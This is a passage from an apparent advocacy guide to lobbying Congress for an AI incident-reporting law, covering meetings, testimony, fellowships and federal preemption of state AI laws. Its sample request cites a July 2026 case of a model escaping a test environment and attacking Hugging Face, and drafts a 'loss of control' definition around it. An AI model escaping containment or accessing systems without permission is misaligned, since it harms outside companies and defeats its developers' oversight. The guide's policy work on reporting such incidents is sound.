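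A bill requiring developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department would probably go to the two House committees that have the FRONTIER Act and, in the Senate, to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If developers had to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency instead, the homeland security committees could claim jurisdiction. Adding a right for victims to sue would probably involve the Judiciary committees. A group that doesn't mind which agency gets the reports has reason to prefer the version that fewer committees have to approve.

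Advocates will need to redo the list in early 2027. When Democrats take control in January, their senior members on each committee would ordinarily become chairs, although the party has to confirm them. The House majority also usually gets about two-thirds of a committee's staff budget, so Democratic committee staffs will be hiring while Republican ones shrink. An advocate who has met only Republican staff should introduce herself to Democratic staff before the holidays.

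### Which offices to meet

Advocates disagree about whether to meet any office that will listen or to concentrate on the few that control a bill.

Akash Wasil held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety, and later described them under the name Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Many of the meetings came from a short mass email to aides who handled technology. About 10 percent of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Only about four aides both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. Wasil found no reliable way to predict which aides these would be, which is a good reason to meet many people.

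ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, works on a larger scale. Its goal is very different from a reporting duty, but its methods would work for either. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) reports that the group briefed 18 members of Congress and over 90 congressional offices in five months with about one staff member. The paper estimates that 18 full-time advocates could meet every member within three to six months.

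The opposing view is that committee chairs and their staff hold so much of the power in Congress that most such meetings can't matter. Offices with little influence over AI have more time for visitors and reason to seem important to them, so the easiest meetings to get may be the least useful. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for binding safety laws, accepts part of this. Green-Lowe writes that even very unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because offices would rather spend half an hour being polite than cause offense by refusing.

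Committee approval doesn't guarantee a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Focusing on committee staff is much better for changing the text of an existing bill, because aides in other offices can't insert language that the chair's staff don't want. Broad outreach is better for finding a sponsor or cosponsors, and for meeting aides who may later move to a committee.

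A small group that wants an incident-reporting duty could start with the six sponsors of H.R. 9925, the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Moran, who has his own reporting bill. It could add the chairs and ranking members of the two House committees and Senate Commerce. That makes at most 16 offices, all with some reason to read the proposal. The group could then send one mass email to every other office, which would take almost no time or money.

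### Asking for a meeting

Requests to meet a member go to the office's scheduler, and requests to meet staff can go straight to the aide who handles technology. The email should name the bill, the specific action sought, the attendees and a few possible dates, preferably two to four weeks away. If anyone attending lives or works in the district, the subject line should mention it. Wasil's email was short, with one or two points about the Center for AI Safety and one about a response to a federal consultation on AI.

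In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) used a randomized experiment to test what many people suspect, that congressional offices meet mainly with donors. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It tried to arrange meetings with all 191 House members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill. In each district it recruited about a dozen of its own members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns.

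The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar members, based on ideology, voting record and seniority, among other things. In each group, they randomly chose one office to receive an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with "local constituents" instead. The emails didn't say which campaigns the donors had given to. If an office did not reply within three business days, it received one reminder and no further emails.

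The table shows the share of offices that offered a meeting with someone at each level or above.

| Most senior person offered | Visitors described as constituents (127 offices) | Visitors described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% |
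| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made offices much more likely to offer a meeting with the member or chief of staff. Eight of the 64 offices that saw it did so, compared with three of the other 127. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The gap for members alone is less certain because it comes from only eight meetings, and it would appear by chance 7 percent of the time. The differences for lower-ranking staff were small enough to be chance.

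This is fairly good news for a researcher with no money to give. Nearly a third of the offices offered ordinary constituents a meeting with a legislative assistant, a district director or someone more senior after at most two emails. Kalla and Broockman think phone calls or visits would have produced more meetings, but they used neither, to avoid compromising the experiment.

The study is limited to one party, one advocacy group and one bill, and it took place more than 13 years ago. Some offices may also have read "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue. The study provides little evidence on whether access changes votes. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the study's two groups, and several of them had never answered the emails. An advocate should not copy the tactic, because mentioning donations next to a request for legislation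 can look like an offer to trade one for the other.

Following up requires fewer resources and carries less risk. García Martínez (2025) recommends in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* writing again after one or two unanswered messages, because success often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. The advice comes from ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, some of whom were grateful for the reminders. It probably applies to Congress too, since American aides have equally crowded inboxes.

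A personal message from a constituent is also likely to get more attention than a form letter. A large number of messages can show an office that many people care, and ControlAI has helped people send over 195,000 to elected officials. But aides tend to count identical messages and send a standard reply. A researcher who lives in the district and writes about her own work gives the aide a reason to call her.

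### Running the meeting

Most meetings last about half an hour. Wasil usually began by asking whether the aide had questions about AI or would rather hear about Wasil's work. Most aides chose the second. Wasil gave an introduction and a few policy ideas, then paused for questions. In 2023 these were often basic, such as how a language model differs from other AI, and many aides were grateful for a patient answer. An aide in late 2026 may have dealt with several AI bills already, so an advocate should find out how much the aide knows before explaining anything.

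The request should come early. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a parliamentarian who interrupts an explanation of the dangers to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" An advocate seeking an incident-reporting duty could tell the aide in the first two minutes that she wants the member to support a particular change to the FRONTIER Act. The aide can then listen to the rest with that decision in mind.

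ControlAI asks lawmakers to add their names to a public statement. In its first 70 or so British briefings, about one in three did, which is encouraging, but that rate probably doesn't apply to Congress. The "70+" and "140+" reports both cover the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and 126 of the 140 introductory briefings were with parliamentarians themselves. In Washington, an advocate usually speaks to an aide who can't commit the member to anything.

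An advocate can talk about Chinese theft of model weights with a Republican office and corporate secrecy with a Democratic one, since a reporting duty addresses both. But she should describe the duty, its costs and the evidence the same way to both, because aides compare notes. When a question is outside her field, she should say so and offer to find someone who knows.

#### Demonstrations and briefings

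Some groups demonstrate AI tools to congressional staff. On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building. According to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*, visitors tried live tools that designed new viruses, created fake audio and misrepresented where drones were deployed. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. He is a trained physicist who was already interested in AI, which suggests that such events may mostly attract the people who need them least. But staff who came to see the demonstrations also met researchers they could call later.

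The Center for AI Policy held panels on subjects such as AI and music or AI and education because an aide who covers schools may come to one of those but would never answer an email about catastrophic risk. Universities can go into more depth. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) describes a three-day workshop where 28 congressional staff studied the benefits and risks of AI. They included aides to Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican.

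### A sample one-page request

Wasil began bringing a printed one-page summary halfway through the trip and regretted not doing so sooner. Wasil's written response to the federal consultation ran to more than 20 pages, which was far too long for most aides. A one-page request for an incident-reporting duty might look like this:

> Federal reporting of serious AI incidents
>
> We request that your office ask the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925 in the 119th Congress) to keep its 72-hour reporting duty when they reintroduce the bill, and to add the two sentences below.
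>
> In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No federal AI law required OpenAI to tell the government. If a model attacks several companies, officials need to know quickly so they can warn the next target.
>
> The July 2026 bill would require a report to the Commerce Department, but it doesn't define "loss of control". It also lets a developer file a report without describing what the model did.
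>
> We propose this text: "Loss of control includes any case in which a frontier model gains access to a computer system without the permission of the system's owner and without a person having directed it to gain that access. A report shall describe, as far as the developer knows, what the model did, which systems it reached and how the developer has responded."
>
> The duty would cover only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, so large developers will already need procedures for this.
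>
> Contact: name, organization, telephone number and email address.

The page leaves out the group's history and the general case for AI safety, which the advocate can cover in person. For a particular office, she could add a sentence about a hospital, university or company in the district that a similar attack might hit.

The proposed definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes a model that misbehaves only inside its developer's own systems, and ordinary hacking in which a criminal tells a model what to attack. The words "that access" prevent a company from arguing that a model's attack on a real server doesn't count because an engineer had directed the model to attack a test server.

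An aide will probably ask several of these questions:

| Question | Short answer |
|---|---|
| What do the companies and other groups think? | Name those that support it, oppose it or haven't replied, and don't guess. |
| Would it hurt start-ups? | Very few train models this large, but one that did would have to report, whatever its revenue. |
| Would it help China catch up? | The duty starts after an incident, so it wouldn't delay a release. Its main cost is staff time. |
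| Aren't the state laws enough? | They send reports to state offices and define incidents differently. California's probably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. |
| What would Commerce do with the reports? | Warn other targets and look for patterns, if Congress gives it the staff. |
| Could the reports expose trade secrets? | Public-records law already protects them. The bill could add protection for security details. |
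| How many reports would there be? | Nobody has a reliable estimate. The narrow definition should keep the number down. |
| Who funds your group? | Name the main funders, including any AI company or foreign source. |

Congressional offices asked Green-Lowe who would oppose a bill more often than they asked almost anything else, because most want to support bills that can pass. An advocate should talk to likely opponents before visiting Congress. She may not change their minds, but she can report their objections accurately, and she may find that a small change to the bill removes one.

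The questions about innovation and China came up in Wasil's meetings too. They are easier to answer for incident reporting than for licensing, because a reporting law doesn't make developers get permission to release a model. The question about Commerce is the hardest to answer well, because the July bill provides no money for the office that would read the reports. An advocate should admit this before the aide finds out.

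### Following up and offering text

The advocate should write the same day to thank the aide, attach the page, and answer any questions that went unanswered in the meeting. García Martínez also tries to ask at the end of every meeting whether a colleague might be interested, and to ask for an introduction if that person is hard to reach.

Kind words from staff mean little, because being pleasant to visitors is part of their job. Better signs of interest are an introduction to a colleague, a further question, or a copy of something the office is drafting. Wasil saw these in only a minority of cases but thought those cases accounted for most of the trip's value. An advocate with limited time should give most of it to offices that show these signs.

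Regular contact with congressional offices takes more staff than advocates may expect. Green-Lowe reports that the Center for AI Policy held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, with the equivalent of about six full-time employees. The center aimed to see most of the aides responsible for AI about once a quarter, but it averaged a little over 50 meetings a quarter, enough to regularly visit only about one in ten of the 535 House and Senate offices. A group with one part-time advocate might manage eight or ten offices.

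Aides who like an idea often ask for bill text. Many asked Wasil, who had none and concluded that people would have taken the proposal more seriously with a short draft. The draft doesn't need perfect legal form, because lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills. An outside group can't instruct those lawyers, but a member's office can send them the group's text. The lawyers need to know exactly who must do what, by when, and what happens if it isn't done.

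The Center for AI Policy went much further and wrote a complete model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later, with Republicans in control of Congress, it published a new version that relied more on private auditors and less on a government agency. According to Green-Lowe, three offices also accepted the center's edits to their own bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting the financial independence of safety officials. None of those bills passed. Green-Lowe didn't name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim, which comes from an appeal for donations to keep the center open.

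Before offering text, groups should decide which parts they could give up. In the sample request, the definition that doesn't require an injury is essential, but the deadline is more flexible. A group could accept Moran's seven-day deadline if that gained a committee chair's support, especially if companies had to report ongoing attacks sooner.

Advocates can also usefully offer a public endorsement, which takes little effort. The Center for AI Policy endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. Green-Lowe argues that when no outside group supports such a bill, members conclude that experts don't consider it important.

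### Commenting on a discussion draft

Sponsors can change a discussion draft more easily than an introduced bill, because they haven't yet asked colleagues to cosponsor it. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office invited feedback from experts and the public in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Hujber, writing for SSTI, an innovation policy nonprofit, noted that the sponsors had set up a House email address for comments.

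The sponsors introduced the bill only seven weeks after releasing the draft, so a group that spent two months on its comments would have been too late. The SAFE AI Act is now also in draft, and a short comment before the new Congress begins may do more good than a thorough one in February.

A comment on a discussion draft has much less legal force than one on a proposed agency rule. An agency must respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down its rule if it ignores them. A bill's sponsor can ignore the comments and doesn't have to publish them. Since a comment on a draft can only persuade, it helps to begin with the sponsors' stated aims. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) calls for a framework that "protects Americans, supports innovation" and keeps the country in the lead. A group asking for better incident reports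 could explain how quick warnings protect American companies from attack.

The most useful comment for an aide is a redline, a copy of the text that marks each deletion and addition. For example, a redline to make smaller developers disclose their risk assessments even if they have no safety framework might read:

> assessments of catastrophic risk ~~conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue~~ **that the developer has conducted, whether or not it has a frontier AI framework**

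Below each change, the group should give a one- or two-sentence reason and a fallback in case the sponsors refuse. Ten changes in order of importance are better than 60 in page order, because the aide may have time to raise only three with the member.

Groups also have to decide whether to criticize a draft in public. When the June draft came out, a safety group's objection appeared in Roll Call the same day. Other members can learn about a draft's problems from public criticism and use its arguments. But it can also annoy a sponsor whose help the group needs, particularly one who asked for private comments. A reasonable compromise is to send the criticism to the sponsor's staff before publishing it and give them time to reply.

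### Testifying

Committee staff choose most witnesses, usually after consulting people they already know. The majority picks most of the panel, and the minority can normally pick at least one witness. A researcher who wants to testify should tell both majority and minority staff what she can speak about and send them a short example of her writing. Staff often need a witness at a week or two's notice, so it helps to be available at short notice.

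A witness submits a written statement in advance. In the House, nongovernmental witnesses must also disclose relevant federal grants and contracts, along with payments from foreign governments. At the hearing, the witness usually has five minutes to speak. Members then take turns asking questions, normally for five minutes each, including the answers. A witness who wants a particular change should put the exact wording in the written statement and mention it in the opening remarks, because it's possible that no member will ask about it.

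Lawmakers' questions can range widely. In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, with executives, academics and policy specialists. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that members asked about sexual deepfakes, federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and military AI that might refuse to take lethal action. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

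Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. His answer is worth studying for witnesses because he gave his view briefly and honestly and gave members something to do. A more worried witness could be equally brief and then ask for incident reporting.

After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions for the record. The committee sets the deadline, often about two weeks, and normally prints the answers with the transcript. These answers deserve as much care as the testimony, and witnesses have time to check facts and can include bill text. They can also suggest questions to a friendly office beforehand, such as which details the Commerce Department would need to warn other companies about an attack.

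Anyone can ask a committee to include a written statement in the hearing record, even if they aren't invited to testify. Few members will read it, but their staff may, and whoever submitted it can send it to other offices as a public document.

### Fellowships

Researchers can also work inside Congress as fellows for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists there since 1973, and newer programs such as TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship place people who know about technology. An outside organization normally pays the fellow, so the office gets an expert almost free.

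Fellows often find practical problems that an outside researcher would miss. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Booth describes an AAAS fellowship with the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Booth points out that a 1974 act already restricts AI in lending by requiring lenders to explain why they refused a loan. But two of the seven federal financial regulators, including the one for mortgages, can't examine the technology companies that supply the firms they oversee. Congress could fix this by extending an existing power, without having to define AI.

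Critics object that whoever pays for fellows can influence Congress without appearing to lobby. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described how Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices. One critic it quoted called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics saw a conflict of interest when fellows worked on rules for AI companies. Others worried that the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as biased hiring software, to distant catastrophes.

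Defenders reply that the offices choose and supervise the fellows, and that funders don't tell the fellows what to advise. Congressional ethics rules also forbid offices to give fellows work that would benefit their sponsor. Defenders add that without fellows, overworked aides would depend even more on company lobbyists for technical advice. Companies have paid for fellows too, including a group of AI specialists that AAAS placed in Congress in 2023 with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others.

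These replies largely answer the charge that funders give fellows orders, but not the broader complaint that funders influence what Congress spends its time on. A funder that pays for ten experts on catastrophic risk and none on hiring software has that influence even if all ten are completely independent. A wider range of funders would help, as would public disclosure of who pays each fellow. Until Congress requires such disclosure, a group whose main donor also pays for a fellow in an office should tell the office about that connection before asking it for anything.

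## Negotiating federal preemption of state AI laws

Most fights over federal AI bills involve preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Safety groups and most Democrats want duties on developers, while many AI companies and Republicans want a single national rule. Neither side has had the votes to get what it wants alone. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. A group that asks Congress for incident reporting will therefore probably have to decide how much preemption it would accept in return.

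In 2025 Obernolte defended a ban on state AI laws. Trahan opposed it, saying Congress shouldn't give tech companies "blanket immunity", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities.

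### The options and their wording

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, but Congress chooses how much state law to displace. The sample wording below is simplified.

| Option | Sample wording | Effect on a stricter state law |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal standard | For ten years, no State may enforce a law regulating AI models. | Unenforceable, and nothing replaces it |
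| Full preemption with a standard | No State may impose a requirement that differs from or adds to this Act. | Gives way to the federal duty |
| Time-limited preemption | This section expires three years after enactment. | Unenforceable until the section expires |
| Preemption of rules on development but not use | No State may regulate how a developer trains or tests a model before release. A State may regulate its use. | Depends on which activity it covers |
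| Federal floor | A State may enforce any provision at least as protective as this Act. | Stays in force |

Sponsors can combine these. The June 2026 draft, for example, had a time limit and covered only development.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that companies keep changing a model after release, through fine-tuning and updates, and that other companies build most consumer tools on top of it. A state law against chatbots that encourage self-harm regulates use, but a company may have to retrain the model to comply.

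If a federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether a state provision is protective enough. Congress gave that decision to a federal agency in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the 1999 law on financial privacy. A group that doesn't trust the Commerce Department to protect state AI laws should ask for the courts to decide instead, although that would be slower.

A federal bill can displace some state law even if it is silent on state law or has a clause preserving it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against a driver who sued over a missing airbag. The federal car safety statute preserved state-law claims, but the suit conflicted with a regulation that let manufacturers choose among safety devices. A bill meant to set a federal floor should therefore state that a stricter state duty does not conflict with the federal scheme merely because it is stricter.

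### From the moratorium to the White House recommendations

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Supporters put this ban there because a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But everything in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote it as a condition on broadband money.

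State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. That vote, which advocates often cite, overstates the opposition. A deal to shorten the ban to five years had just collapsed, and senators who had wanted the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

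House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Reports of their plan appeared on November 17, and Trump publicly supported it the next day (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added that supporters were looking for another bill.

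Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows Butler's objections through the year.

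The order preempts nothing by itself, as Butler says, but its threat to broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). This happened even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to list the onerous state laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Elsewhere, legislators in both parties kept introducing AI bills.

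PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the White House and House Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. On March 20 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". They covered seven priorities, including protecting children. EPIC called the recommendations light on protection. They have no legal force, but they give advocates a good idea of what the president might sign.

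The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would override at least some state AI laws but leave states some consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn had sponsored the amendment that killed the moratorium in 2025, but she evidently did not oppose all preemption. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* described her draft as unlikely to advance as written but predicted that parts of it would return in narrower bills.

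Federal agencies have also continued to push against state AI laws. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC answered that the FTC can't preempt state law.

### The preemption clauses in the 2026 bills

#### The June draft

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have preempted, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, listed California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of the state's watermarking law as preempted. It described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" without explaining how that differed from being preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing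 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws, which is hard to reconcile with the document from Trahan's office.

The phrase "specifically regulating" worried lawyers, Bullock explains, because its scope falls somewhere between that of "relating to" and "expressly regulates", and Congress has never used it in a preemption clause before. Courts read "relating to" very broadly in these clauses. They read "expressly regulates" narrowly, so in the federal law on junk email, where it appears, it covers only state laws that name the subject.

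Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model might count as regulating development. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have preempted AB 2013, Colorado's new law, and parts of a Texas law against AI made to produce child sexual abuse material, and that it might have preempted many state chatbot laws for children.

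#### The July bill

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has a narrower clause with no expiry date. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases of AI. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the dataset summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

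The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, or obligations that a state creates after the act passes. On the second reading, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would stay in force. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names all three laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors intended the first reading, but a court might give the text more weight than a summary. An advocate could propose the second reading as a compromise that would keep the existing state laws and block only later ones.

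The clause also preempts more state law than the bill replaces. The federal duty to report incidents covers only developers of frontier models, but the preemption clause covers incidents involving "an AI model", and its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds one. The clause might stop a state from requiring makers of diagnostic software to report failures of their safety controls, even though no rule in the bill would apply to those companies. The heading refers to "frontier AI incident reporting", which would help the state in court, but changing "artificial intelligence developers" to "frontier developers" would settle the question.

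#### The November proposals and the Senate

Under the "floor preemption" in Trahan's November revision, more protective state laws would stand, and the federal rules would apply where a state has weaker ones or none. The outline of the SAFE AI Act also sets a floor. In the Senate, the duty-of-care bill that Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws. Anyone planning to endorse the MONITOR Act should first check its text for a clause on state law.

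### The case for one national rule

A company can't easily train a separate version of a frontier model for each state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. A state law isn't invalid just because it affects people in other states, as the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a case about a California law that affected farmers elsewhere. Companies that want relief from differing state rules therefore usually need it from Congress.

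A national regulator could also be more effective than the states. Bullock points out that Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so the state could do little about lenient auditors. The Commerce Department could set standards for auditors and revoke their licenses. California has no realistic way to make xAI improve the cursory safety framework it published under SB 53, but a federal agency could if it had the power to set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain. If a model threatens national security, the federal government will have to deal with it anyway.

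Some companies would accept the states' rules if they applied nationally. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. CSIS suggests that the modest state laws could be a blueprint for a federal framework that preempts them and reduces compliance costs.

The cost argument for preemption is weaker for frontier AI laws than for AI laws in general. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical, so a company can write one framework for all of them. Reporting deadlines and definitions differ, but filing three incident reports instead of one is a small expense for a large frontier developer. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule, which would remove some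 of the duplication without preemption. Companies have more reason to worry about the laws that 50 state legislatures might pass in the future.

### The case for leaving states free

All US frontier safety laws are state laws. If the ten-year moratorium had passed in July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to pass their own laws. Congress would also have had less state law to copy. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

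How well a federal ceiling works depends on the agency that enforces it and on Congress's willingness to raise it. Commerce could write weak rules or fail to hire the people to enforce good ones. The July bill lets state attorneys general sue under the federal standard, which helps if Commerce is slow to enforce it, but states couldn't make the standard stricter. If models become much more dangerous by 2028, a state that wanted stricter rules would have to wait for Congress to act.

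That was the main complaint about the June draft. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling, and called preempting the states a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it didn't offer enough to justify preemption. State legislators published an open letter opposing the draft. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) also quotes a prediction that the industry would use the preemption clause in court against state laws that the clause's sponsors never meant it to cover.

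### LawAI's argument for fixing the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big tech companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return".

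Bullock disagreed with both, but also concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Bullock's argument starts with the events of June 12, when the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Officials had improvised with powers that Congress designed for other purposes, and the company had no proper chance to contest the decision. Bullock thinks officials will keep improvising until Congress gives them a better process, and that Congress should start before the next emergency because an agency needs years to build expertise.

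The June draft would have started that work by funding CAISI and letting it write rules and license auditors. Haworth's "nothing in return" was therefore wrong, at least on frontier safety. But Bullock agreed with the critics that the draft would have taken too much authority from states in exchange. It had no child safety provisions to replace the state laws it might have overridden, and its greater harm would have been to block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Bullock proposed "one-to-one preemption", in which a federal audit duty displaces state audit duties, a federal reporting duty displaces state reporting duties, and states keep everything else.

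The July bill came close to that on scope, but not on its other terms. The sponsors dropped the three-year limit, the funding for CAISI and the whistleblower section, so states would lose less authority, but permanently and to a weaker agency. ARI called the bill an improvement that still needed critical changes, including to its preemption language.

Bullock had also challenged the commission to name a bill that was adequate, which was a fair question in July. The SAFE AI Act is now a plausible answer because it offers stronger federal powers and leaves stricter state laws in place, though only one Republican backs it.

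### What would survive of the three state laws

The table shows how four of these texts would affect the main provisions of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It uses the House-passed version of the moratorium and assumes that courts would read "new" in the July bill as its sponsors intended. The last column assumes that a federal floor would contain the same duties as the July bill.

| State provision | 2025 moratorium | July bill: full preemption in three areas | June draft: development rules, for three years | Federal floor |
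|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (all three) | Lost | Lost | Lost | Stay where at least as strict |
| 15-day incident reports (California) | Lost | Lost | Probably lost | Give way to 72 hours |
| 72-hour incident reports (New York, Illinois) | Lost | Lost | Probably lost | Stay, if equal rules count |
| Annual audits (Illinois) | Lost | Lost | Lost | Stay where at least as strict |
| Developer registration (New York) | Lost | Probably lost | Unclear | Stays where at least as strict |
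| Ban on misleading safety statements (California) | Lost | Probably lost | Probably lost | Stays |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | Unclear | Probably stays | Unclear | Stays |
| Plan for a public computing cluster (California) | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The June draft combined two of the options. If its limit on development rules had been permanent, the results would have been the same, except that states would never have gotten their provisions back.

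It is unclear whether the June draft would have preempted state requirements to report incidents, because it exempted "post-deployment activities" from preemption. New York could have argued that reports about a released model fall under this exemption, though Trahan's office plainly expected federal law to replace the state requirements.

The July bill would probably not preempt California's whistleblower protection, because section 9 covers disclosures "by a developer", and an employee who writes to the attorney general is not the developer. A preemption clause covering everything "relating to" frontier models might override that protection.

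The July bill would also preempt some of California's transparency report requirements but, oddly, not others. The state could still make a company list the languages its model supports, but could no longer make it disclose how it tested the model for catastrophic risk. California would probably also lose its ban on misleading safety statements, although prosecutors could still challenge them under the state's general law against deceptive business practices.

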